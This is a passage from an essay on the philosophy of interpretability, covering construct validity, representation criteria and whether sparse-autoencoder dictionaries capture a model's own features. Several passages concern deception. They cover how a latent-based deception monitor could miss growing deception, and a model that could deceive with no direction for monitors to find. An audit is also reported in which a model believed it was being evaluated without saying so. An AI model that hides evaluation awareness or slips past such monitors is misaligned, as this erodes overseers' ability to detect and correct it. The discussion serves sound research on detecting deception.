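Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and anxiety, which they cannot observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed it as construct validity, the question of whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The same question applies to latents, because anyone can compute how strongly a latent activates on a text, but labeling it "deception" is an interpretation of those numbers.

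Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus an error,

X = T + E,

and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is perfectly reliable. Reliability still limits what validation can show. If errors are independent, the correlation between two measures can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, that is about 0.67, even if both measure exactly the same thing. Song and colleagues are in effect asking for reliability.

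In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validation takes two kinds of evidence. Different methods should agree when they measure the same concept (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). Without evidence of discriminant validity, agreement may only show that the methods share a bias. Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several concepts with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

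### A matrix for deception and sarcasm

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a latent has been correctly labelled "deception". Sarcasm is a good comparison because a sarcastic speaker also says something untrue, but without meaning to fool anyone. She collects 400 texts, 100 for each combination of deceptive or not and sarcastic or not, so the two concepts are uncorrelated in her sample.

She then scores every text for both concepts in three ways. The latent score is how strongly the latent with that label activates, and the probe score is the weighted sum from a linear probe. For the steering score, she searches for the direction that most increases deceptive (or sarcastic) replies when added to the activations, then measures how far each text's activation lies along it. The correlations below are invented.

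| | Latent, deception | Latent, sarcasm | Probe, deception | Probe, sarcasm | Steering, deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, sarcasm | *0.30* | | | | |
| Probe, deception | **0.70** | 0.18 | | | |
| Probe, sarcasm | 0.15 | **0.66** | *0.35* | | |
| Steering, deception | **0.60** | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.14 | |
| Steering, sarcasm | 0.12 | **0.58** | 0.16 | **0.62** | *0.32* |

The six bold cells compare different methods for the same concept and must be high. The italic cells compare the two concepts under the same method, and the plain cells compare them under different methods. All the italic and plain cells must be clearly lower than the bold ones. The italic cells are usually somewhat higher than the plain ones, because scores from the same method share its quirks. In this sample, a perfect set of methods would bring both to zero.

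Different failures of the matrix support different conclusions. Suppose the two latents correlated at 0.80 with each other but at only 0.40 with the probe and steering scores for their own concepts. The latents would then share more with each other than with the concepts they are labeled for, perhaps because both respond to exaggerated wording. If instead every cell were about 0.65, the three deception scores would agree as well as they do in the table, and a researcher who had never measured sarcasm would take this as confirmation. But all six scores would be tracking something common to both concepts, such as untrue statements. The realist could still be right that the model has a feature there, but "deception" would be the wrong name for it.

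A low number in a bold cell is harder to interpret, because one of the methods may be unreliable or the methods may be measuring different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that "feature" can refer to different quantities in different papers, so researchers should first state exactly which quantity each method targets.

Researchers already make such comparisons elsewhere in AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the method to 56 benchmarks and checks whether those for the same concept rank models more similarly than those for different concepts.

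### How latents score on a validity checklist

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for judging claims about the internal parts of neural networks. The website that presents it, last updated in May 2026, names no author or institution, so readers can judge its verdicts only by the reasons given for them. Its criteria come from the philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself. It sorts claims into five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated".

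Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the evidence for SAE latents as a class as weak in all five areas. It places most latents in any dictionary in the lowest tier, "proposed", which is for claims that are clear enough to test but lack evidence of a causal role. The best latents, which recur across seeds and respond to steering, come close to the next tier, "causally suggestive". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* also puts the claim that linear probes reveal what a model represents in the lowest tier. The explanation of the clock-arithmetic network reaches the top tier, but only as a finding about a toy model.

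Latents lack some of the evidence a realist would most want. Other training runs reproduce only part of a dictionary, other methods have not clearly found the same features, and researchers rarely rule out other labels. For example, a "deception" latent might instead respond to long sentences, or to formal language with negation. The usual evidence for a label is also partly circular, because it consists of the examples that suggested the label.

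The case study's matrix for SAE latents compares two SAE seeds, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights. Only one of the six comparisons, the one between the two seeds, has a result, which is low to moderate overlap for most latents. This overlap measures reliability, since both scores come from the same method. The matrix also has no second concept, so even a complete version could show only convergence. Chanin and colleagues compared latents with probes for first letters, although the site states that there are no comparisons across methods. The site's criticism is fairer for abstract labels such as "deception", where a test against sarcasm would be more informative than another list of top examples.

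### Help from entity realism

Some philosophers defend a more modest realism, about things rather than whole theories. Ian Hacking held that physicists can believe in electrons because they can spray them and use them as tools, even if the theory of electrons later changes. He also counted it as evidence that a tiny structure is real when microscopes that work on different principles all show it. Nancy Cartwright held that accepting a causal explanation means accepting that the cause exists.

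Bence Nanay, who has defended entity realism about mental representations, narrows the commitment further. *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism* (Khalili 2023) explains that Nanay thinks entity realists should be realists only about singular representations, which concern particular things. This would suit a cautious interpretability researcher, who could believe that part of the activation on one French sentence made the model continue in French without believing that all concepts are directions or that any dictionary is correct. The drawback is that a label such as "deception" covers thousands of cases, and finding a real cause in each does not show that they all have the same cause.

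Khalili's own proposal brings general types back in: instances of a type of property may count as real insofar as only they can be inferred from evidence from several independent ways of detecting them. The word "only" reflects Matthias Egg's requirement that no other hypothesis seriously explains the evidence. Egg also requires that someone could in principle modify the property, with a clear idea of what would then change. His example is the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 to explain energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. Niels Bohr suggested instead that energy is conserved only on average, which accounted for the observations without naming a cause. Latents easily meet the modification condition, because researchers can change an activation exactly as they like. Ruling out other hypotheses is much harder, as the rival labels for "deception" show.

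Hacking's argument from manipulation is also weaker when applied to model features. Physicists can spray electrons only if electrons exist, but a researcher can add any direction to an activation, including one the model never produces by itself, and the output may well change. Successful steering therefore shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but not that the direction was already a feature of the model. Interventions on something the model itself has produced, at its usual strength, are closer to what Hacking had in mind.

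### What would count against the view

The claim that one label names a real feature of the model is fairly easy to test. Mechanistic Validity's case study suggests that, for a "deception" latent, this claim would lose support if steering along the latent did not make outputs more deceptive, or if an SAE trained with another seed had no overlapping latent. High correlations between the latent and sarcasm would count against the label, though not against the existence of some feature.

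A broader challenge to the general view comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which questions whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the correct way to divide up an animal. The best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control it or to detect deception. Feature splitting is a problem only if we assume there is one right level of detail.

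A realist can accept much of this. Commas and punctuation could both be features of the model, just as cells and organs are both parts of an animal. Recurrence of the same latents in networks with random weights would be more damaging, because it would then come from the text or the method and not from anything the model had learned. The worst result for realists would be two dictionaries that predicted activations and the effects of interventions equally well, but whose features could not be matched or nested inside one another. At least one dictionary would then succeed without describing the model's own features. The no-miracles argument relies on such a coincidence being too unlikely to take seriously.

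## The view that a model represents only what it uses

A latent can appear in every dictionary and agree with every probe even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Some philosophers therefore think that no amount of agreement between methods can show that a model represents something. They also require causal use, meaning that in ordinary operation, later steps of the computation read the information and the output depends on it.

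### Information that no later step reads

The toy activation for "lamp" illustrates the problem. It was (2.2, 1.6), of which the "starts with L" latent contributed 2 × (0.6, 0.8), and a probe also detected the L. Suppose the later layers use only one quantity from this activation, 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, which is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.8. Ablating the latent leaves (1, 0), which also gives 0.8, because the later layers read along a direction at right angles to the latent's. New seeds and better probes would still detect the L, because the information is there, but that information would not affect anything the model did.

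*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how this could happen in a real model. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have contained only the history of moves, and the probes could have learned the rules during their own training and used them to work out the board. To rule this out, researchers had to edit the state of a square in the activations and check whether the model's next move changed to match. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that it did.

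The argument for requiring use is that representations are supposed to explain a model's answers. If a model gave a wrong answer because it represented a noun as a verb, correcting that representation should improve the answer. Information that no later step uses cannot explain any answer. Without some such requirement, far too much would count as a representation, since almost everything correlates with something else, as smoke does with fire.

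### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into the tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow. She divides a model into the layers that produce an activation and the layers that turn it into an output. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform the task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers disagree about the details.

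A probe can test for information. Suppose that the property Z is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and that both are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about it. The information that the activation h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the initial uncertainty and H(Z | h) is what remains for someone who knows h. A probe's expected prediction loss, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits about Z. Some of this may come from the identity of the word itself, so Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure only what an activation adds to such a baseline. Even then, the model may not use the information.

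Harding illustrates use with the sentence "The man with the children … at us", where the language model BERT fills in the verb and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about singular and plural from the activation. If BERT was using that information, the two forms should become about equally likely. The output must get worse in this specific way to count as evidence of use. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. A change to 50% each would be evidence of use, but a change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not, because the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

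The removal also has to meet two conditions. First, it must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation. Harding suggests counting a probe as plausible only if it is successful and simple enough to stand in for the later layers. Second, the removal must leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise the researcher might damage BERT's information about which noun is the subject and mistake the resulting errors for evidence about singular and plural. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly requires that removing one internal concept should not damage others. Real experiments can only approximate these conditions. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

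To illustrate misrepresentation, she imagines that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", possibly because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the part-of-speech information in the activation to "noun" and leave everything else alone. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. A model with no representation of parts of speech would instead have no such information in its activations to correct.

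### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman's account is similar but has no condition about misrepresentation. On his view, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing.
2. The system is able to exploit the information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, which means behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
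4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

He argues that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary. His main example is a map of Toronto. If its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, its information about streets would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because the owner doesn't use the map for anything related to ink.

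Harding wants representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. Yetman objects that neither explains anything unless the explanation includes the algorithm that uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, will do well by staying on the highways. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, even though nobody can know something false.

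These cases show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but they do not count against Harding's criterion, which only requires that misrepresentation be possible. The highway map clearly meets this requirement because it misrepresents the side streets. The example of knowledge is harder to answer, though a defender of Harding could say that "knowledge" refers to states that happen to be true and might have been false.

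Dropping the criterion also makes it harder to choose a label. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss a brain area that responds to faces and, let us suppose, to electrical sockets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area is a faultless detector of "faces or face-like objects". Its response to sockets is a mistake only if its job is to detect faces. Similarly, a "deception" latent that is active on sarcasm may be misrepresenting sarcasm as deception, or it may be correctly representing something broader, such as untrue statements. Researchers need a standard of error to decide between these labels. Yetman's conditions do not supply one, and he leaves open how the content of a model's representations is determined.

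### Thirty-seven airplane detectors

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes a simpler definition. Part of a model represents a learned concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

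Freiesleben uses this definition to criticise claims that single units of image classifiers represent concepts. One influential study compared the area of an image where a unit was most active with the area that people had labelled as, for example, an airplane. It counted the unit as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the two areas combined. By this standard, the classifier ResNet had up to 37 airplane units. A follow-up study found that removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that the units responded to concepts without playing the role of those concepts.

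The low threshold is a good reason to doubt the labels, but the small losses are harder to interpret. Freiesleben infers that ResNet would still recognise most airplanes with all 37 units removed. That does not follow if the units are redundant, because removing all of them might then do a lot of harm even though removing any one does little. Yetman compares this to a house set alight by a kitchen fire and a bolt of lightning at the same moment, when either one alone would have burned it down. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that one unit holds one concept, but they are only weak evidence about representations spread over many units, which Freiesleben allows for. Directions in the activations, such as those of SAE latents, are usually spread over many units.

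### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a language model has something like beliefs. They look for an internal representation that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

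Accuracy means that the tag is mostly right about things the model should know. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test statements, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in the original data.

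Coherence means that the tags fit together logically and do not depend on phrasing. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same tag if its two halves are swapped. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should get opposite tags, even though no one knows which is true. But what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so this standard does not rule out the same rivals.

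Uniformity means that one way of reading the tag works for every subject. If the same direction stood for truth in statements about cities and for falsehood in statements about numbers, the tag would fail this requirement. Researchers can test for this invariance by changing the topic, which should not matter, and checking whether the direction still separates true from false. Someone who thinks representation requires use can therefore also require the kind of stability that realists look for. But unlike realists, Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a uniform tag would let people read a model's beliefs on questions to which nobody knows the answer.

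A model could instead track truth with a separate direction for each topic, and use all of them. There is some weak evidence for this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They add that what counts as uniform depends on the available tools, so a model that fails a uniformity test now might pass once researchers have a theory of where to look. Uniformity is therefore a better guide to whether a probe can be trusted on new topics than to whether the model represents truth at all.

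To test for use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella, and a researcher then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. Such tests are harder to design than tests of grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should change the verb in a known way. The effect of a belief also depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs are as useful to a model that is trying to deceive as to an honest one, but the two will write different things.

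### Present, usable and used

Baker and colleagues sort the different meanings that researchers across fields give to "representation" into three levels. At the weakest level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At the next, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that later steps could read. For example, the signal leaving the eye contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process it much further before a simple decoder could read it. At the strongest level, the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

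Most tests of recurrence reach only the middle level. Agreement between an SAE and a linear probe shows that information is present in a form easy to read. Stability across languages or media gives similar evidence. Baker and colleagues count invariance as a kind of usability, because a signal for "cat" that is the same whether the cat is seen or heard can feed into more kinds of later processing. A test usually needs an intervention to reach the strongest level.

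Baker and colleagues do not think the stronger senses are more correct. Engineers who plan to retrain a model for a new task may need only usable information, whether or not the original model used it, but someone who wants to explain a particular answer needs to know what the model used. Evidence of use can also leave out what the weaker senses cover. Biologists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about what that part represents. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the part of the network that carries it, from its content, the thing it represents. An ablation may identify the vehicle without showing whether "deception" is the right name for its content.

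### Idle information and changes of task

Information that is usable but idle is a less clear case. Baker and colleagues point out that a brain may hold something in working memory that turns out not to be needed, so it has no visible effect on behaviour. It still seems reasonable to say that the memory system used it. A plausible use requirement should therefore allow a representation to be idle on some occasions, as long as later steps read it and it can affect the output on others. The L in the toy example would fail even this requirement because the later layers never read it.

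Whether use has to be shown separately for each task is more controversial. Harding defines representation relative to a task. Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little, because a map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. But his own account still depends partly on the task, since he accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the tasks and conditions.

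Whether a test finds that a model uses a representation can depend on the task. Late in a game of Othello, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. A researcher who tested only late moves might conclude that the model does not use its representation of the board, but tests on earlier moves would show that it does. A positive result may also fail to hold on other tasks. For example, a "deception" latent that affects answers to true-or-false questions may play no part when the model is negotiating a price.

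### A realist's reply

Realists can argue that recurrence is indirect evidence of use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that training rewards a language model only for better predictions. It will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if that helps it predict the next word. So if the model has learned a feature, it probably uses it somewhere. But this argument applies only to distinctions that training produced, and an activation also contains much information that passes through from the input. Realists would first have to show that a recurring latent does not just reflect that information.

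Defenders of robustness tests can also reply that evidence of use needs robustness too, because the test for use depends on agreement between detectors. Under Harding's conditions, an ablation has to make every plausible probe for a property fail without affecting probes for other properties. A researcher who trusted a single probe might remove only one of several copies of the information, see no change in the output, and wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

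The two views still differ on a latent that every method finds but no later step uses. A realist could call it a real feature that the model doesn't use, while Harding would say that the model carries the information without representing it. The difference matters in practice if someone uses such a latent to monitor a model for deception. Further training could make the model more deceptive without changing the latent, because nothing the model does depends on it.

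## The view that a learned dictionary reflects the analyst's choices

A researcher training an SAE must choose a layer, training text, width, architecture and level of sparsity. These choices affect which latents appear, as feature splitting shows for width. Some researchers conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations and should not be read as the model's own list of concepts. They can accept that latents help people find things in a model, and even that many latents recur, but they doubt that there is a single correct list or that an SAE would find it if there were.

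### The strong feature hypothesis

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates several claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activations. The strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all of them are. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity are both true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. Researchers have proposed using such a list for safety, by checking whether each feature is dangerous.

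Smith thinks considerable evidence supports the weak hypothesis, but that the claims beyond it are probably false. Finding many directions for simple concepts does not show that a network stores everything as directions, because the method is best at finding those cases.

One of Smith's objections is that a network could use a direction to store a variable that corresponds to nothing in its input or output, like the count a program keeps when it repeats a step ten times. A researcher who labelled latents from example texts would struggle to make sense of such a variable. Labels can also mislead about a latent's role. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ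 from one context to another.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without any part of it standing for that knowledge. A chess player probably has a mental picture of the board, but the rule for moving knights may exist only in the many small processes that together produce legal moves. Similarly, a chess program that searches hundreds of moves ahead can pick the better of two moves without storing its reasons. If deception worked like this, a model could deceive people without a "deception" direction for an SAE to find.

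### Fifty variables and a giraffe

A thought experiment from an online discussion of SAEs shows how a dictionary could mislead even about a model that has definite variables of its own. Imagine a model with sixty layers that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers encode what the user wants as fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The last thirty draw the picture from those numbers alone. They have no variable for "giraffe", but some combinations of the fifty numbers happen to produce one. If a researcher set the numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data had contained no unicorns.

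Now suppose the researcher trains an SAE on one of the later layers, using requests for many different animals. Every drawing uses all fifty variables, so latents that matched the variables would often be active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With one latent per animal, each drawing needs only one active latent. The SAE would therefore probably learn "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". These labels would fit their examples. Other seeds might well produce the same animals, because the animals come from the requests. But to understand how the later layers draw, the researcher would need the fifty variables.

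Another participant replied that a language model is different because it has a huge number of tasks and works on roughly one at a time. The variables for drawing animals would be inactive while the model was translating Latin, so they would be sparse after all. A dictionary also has a limited number of latents, so if it has to cover every task, it may do better to use 50 on animals than 1,000. This makes SAEs more plausible for language models, but it also means that what the dictionary learns depends heavily on the width the analyst chooses, since a wide enough dictionary has room for all 1,000 animals.

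### Two dictionaries for one plane

Two different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well, even if they have the same width. Suppose the drawing model has only two variables, size and furriness, both measured relative to the average animal. Eight equally common animals lie 45 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1 around the average. A cow is large with average fur, at (1, 0), and a bear is large and furry, at (0.71, 0.71).

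A trait dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), labelled "large", "furry", "small" and "hairless". It writes the cow as 1 × "large" and the bear as 0.71 × "large" plus 0.71 × "furry". An animal dictionary has the four diagonal directions instead, labelled "bear", "mouse", "frog" and "hippo". It writes the bear as 1 × "bear". The cow becomes 0.71 × "bear" plus 0.71 × "hippo", or

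0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0),

apart from rounding. The other six animals follow the same pattern.

| | Trait dictionary | Animal dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Animals written with one latent | 4 | 4 |
| Animals written with two latents | 4 | 4 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average total strength | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The two dictionaries therefore have exactly the same loss, whatever the weight of the sparsity penalty. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the strengths for either one. Training could produce the dictionary of traits or the dictionary of animals, depending on something as irrelevant as the random starting weights.

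A wider SAE with eight latents could give each animal its own latent, which lowers both the average number of active latents and their average total strength to 1. This improves the loss but moves the dictionary further from the model's two variables. In a similar example from Smith, a model might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a wide SAE could learn a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". In the extreme case, an SAE could have a separate latent for every example in its training data.

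### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Realists can reply that a plane with four directions is a special case. Under certain conditions, mathematicians have proved that only one sparse dictionary fits the data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that there are m true directions and prove uniqueness under four conditions:

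1. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most k of the true directions.
2. Two different sums of at most k true directions never give the same activation. This is called the spark condition, and it requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent.
3. The data include enough varied examples of every possible set of k directions.
4. The learned dictionary also has m directions and reconstructs every activation exactly, using at most k of them at a time.

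The learned directions must then match the true ones, except that their order, scale and sign may differ.

The proof is short when k is 1. Each activation is then a multiple of one true direction and also of one learned direction, so each true direction has a parallel learned one. Two true directions cannot be parallel to the same learned direction, because they would then be parallel to each other, which violates the spark condition. Since both dictionaries have m directions, they match one to one. In the animal example k is 2, so the spark condition would require any four directions to be independent, which is impossible in a plane because at most two directions there can be independent.

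Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a broader result that allows the rival dictionary to differ in size and sparsity. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of M "atomic" features, with at most K present at once, and that the directions satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition. They also assume that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together in varied strengths. Then no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation using fewer than K directions for each, and one with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.

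They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another new word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better. But if the person never saw one without the other, nothing would favour separate words.

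Smith's coloured shapes show why richness matters. They are not rich, because no shape is both red and blue. Nine latents can therefore describe them with one active latent per shape, while the six true directions need two. Many ordinary concepts exclude each other in the same way. For example, a word cannot start with both L and S.

### Whether real activations meet the conditions

Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet all these conditions, and practical SAEs fail at least one, exact reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of this error when an SAE's output replaces the real activation at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

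Checking directly whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large dictionaries in general. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE meets the condition, but the proof assumes exact sparsity and, again, perfect reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow a unique sparse description. The paper adds that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, may be too simple to find that description even if it exists.

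Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each possible set of k directions are enough to guarantee a unique dictionary. If activations used 50 directions at a time out of 73,728, the number Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, there would be more than 10¹⁷⁸ such sets, too many to cover. A dictionary may still be unique with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Other recent proofs avoid some of these requirements but add others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that two of them rely on specific assumptions about the data, such as extreme sparsity.

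Peng and colleagues say that their theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and they note that such a strong conclusion could count against the assumption that led to it. They therefore also prove an approximate version, in which a dictionary that is too small and has some error still recovers the most common features, provided that its sparsity is about right and the data are well behaved. This leads to testable predictions, including one about larger dictionaries and one about the choice of training text.

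To test the second, they trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. So the analyst's choice of text matters a good deal but does not determine everything. The theory does predict some mismatch, since a feature that is common in one body of text may be rare in another. The shared latents could also reflect patterns found in all kinds of text, whether or not the models compute with them.

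### What follows from having a choice

The evidence is very different for the claims that a dictionary is chosen, that it is arbitrary, and that the model has no ontology, meaning no concepts or variables of its own. It is easy to move from each claim to the next without noticing the difference.

Analysts do choose their dictionaries, since somebody has to set the width. But a dictionary would be arbitrary only if nothing about the model favoured it over its rivals. In the animal example, the loss does not favour traits over animals, but an intervention could. Suppose one later step sets the size of the drawing from the first number and another sets its texture from the second. Adding "large" then changes only the size, while adding "bear" changes both. The trait dictionary gives a simpler account of what the later layers do, and a researcher could discover this by experiment. If a later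 step instead responded specially to large, furry animals, that would be some evidence for the animal dictionary.

The claim that models have no ontology is the most sweeping and has the least support. The giraffe example depends on the opposite being true, because the dictionary is misleading only if the model really computes with fifty variables. Recent work on neurons also suggests that analysts can reject SAEs as a guide without giving up on the model's own units. The neurons come with the network, so the analyst does not choose them.

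Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought, and that an SAE is a second model that people study instead of the original. In the last layer of the image model InceptionV1, the share of interpretable neurons rose from almost none to 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be summarized briefly.

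In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John.

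These results are good evidence that models have units that do not depend on training an SAE, but labelling those units still involves judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight to give weak activations. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a list of neurons is not yet a list of what the model represents.

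### Choosing a dictionary for the task

An analyst can also set aside which dictionary is correct and ask which works best for a particular purpose. On this pragmatic view, an analyst who wants to monitor a model for deception should compare latents, probes and neurons on that task, and may use a different tool to steer the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

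In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards specific problems in making advanced AI go well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda proposes judging methods by their results on measurable tasks that stand in for safety goals. He cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

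Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. It long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and a complete dictionary would have served that aim. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigation. The change reflects a judgement about what is urgent, and would make sense even if models had a unique list of features.

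Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still calls SAEs a valuable tool and introduces a new "turn-averaged" version. But Anthropic now also uses methods without a dictionary of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. The Jacobian lens instead uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts there as words. Analysts still make choices with this method. For example, the extended version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 filters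 out words that its developers consider spurious.

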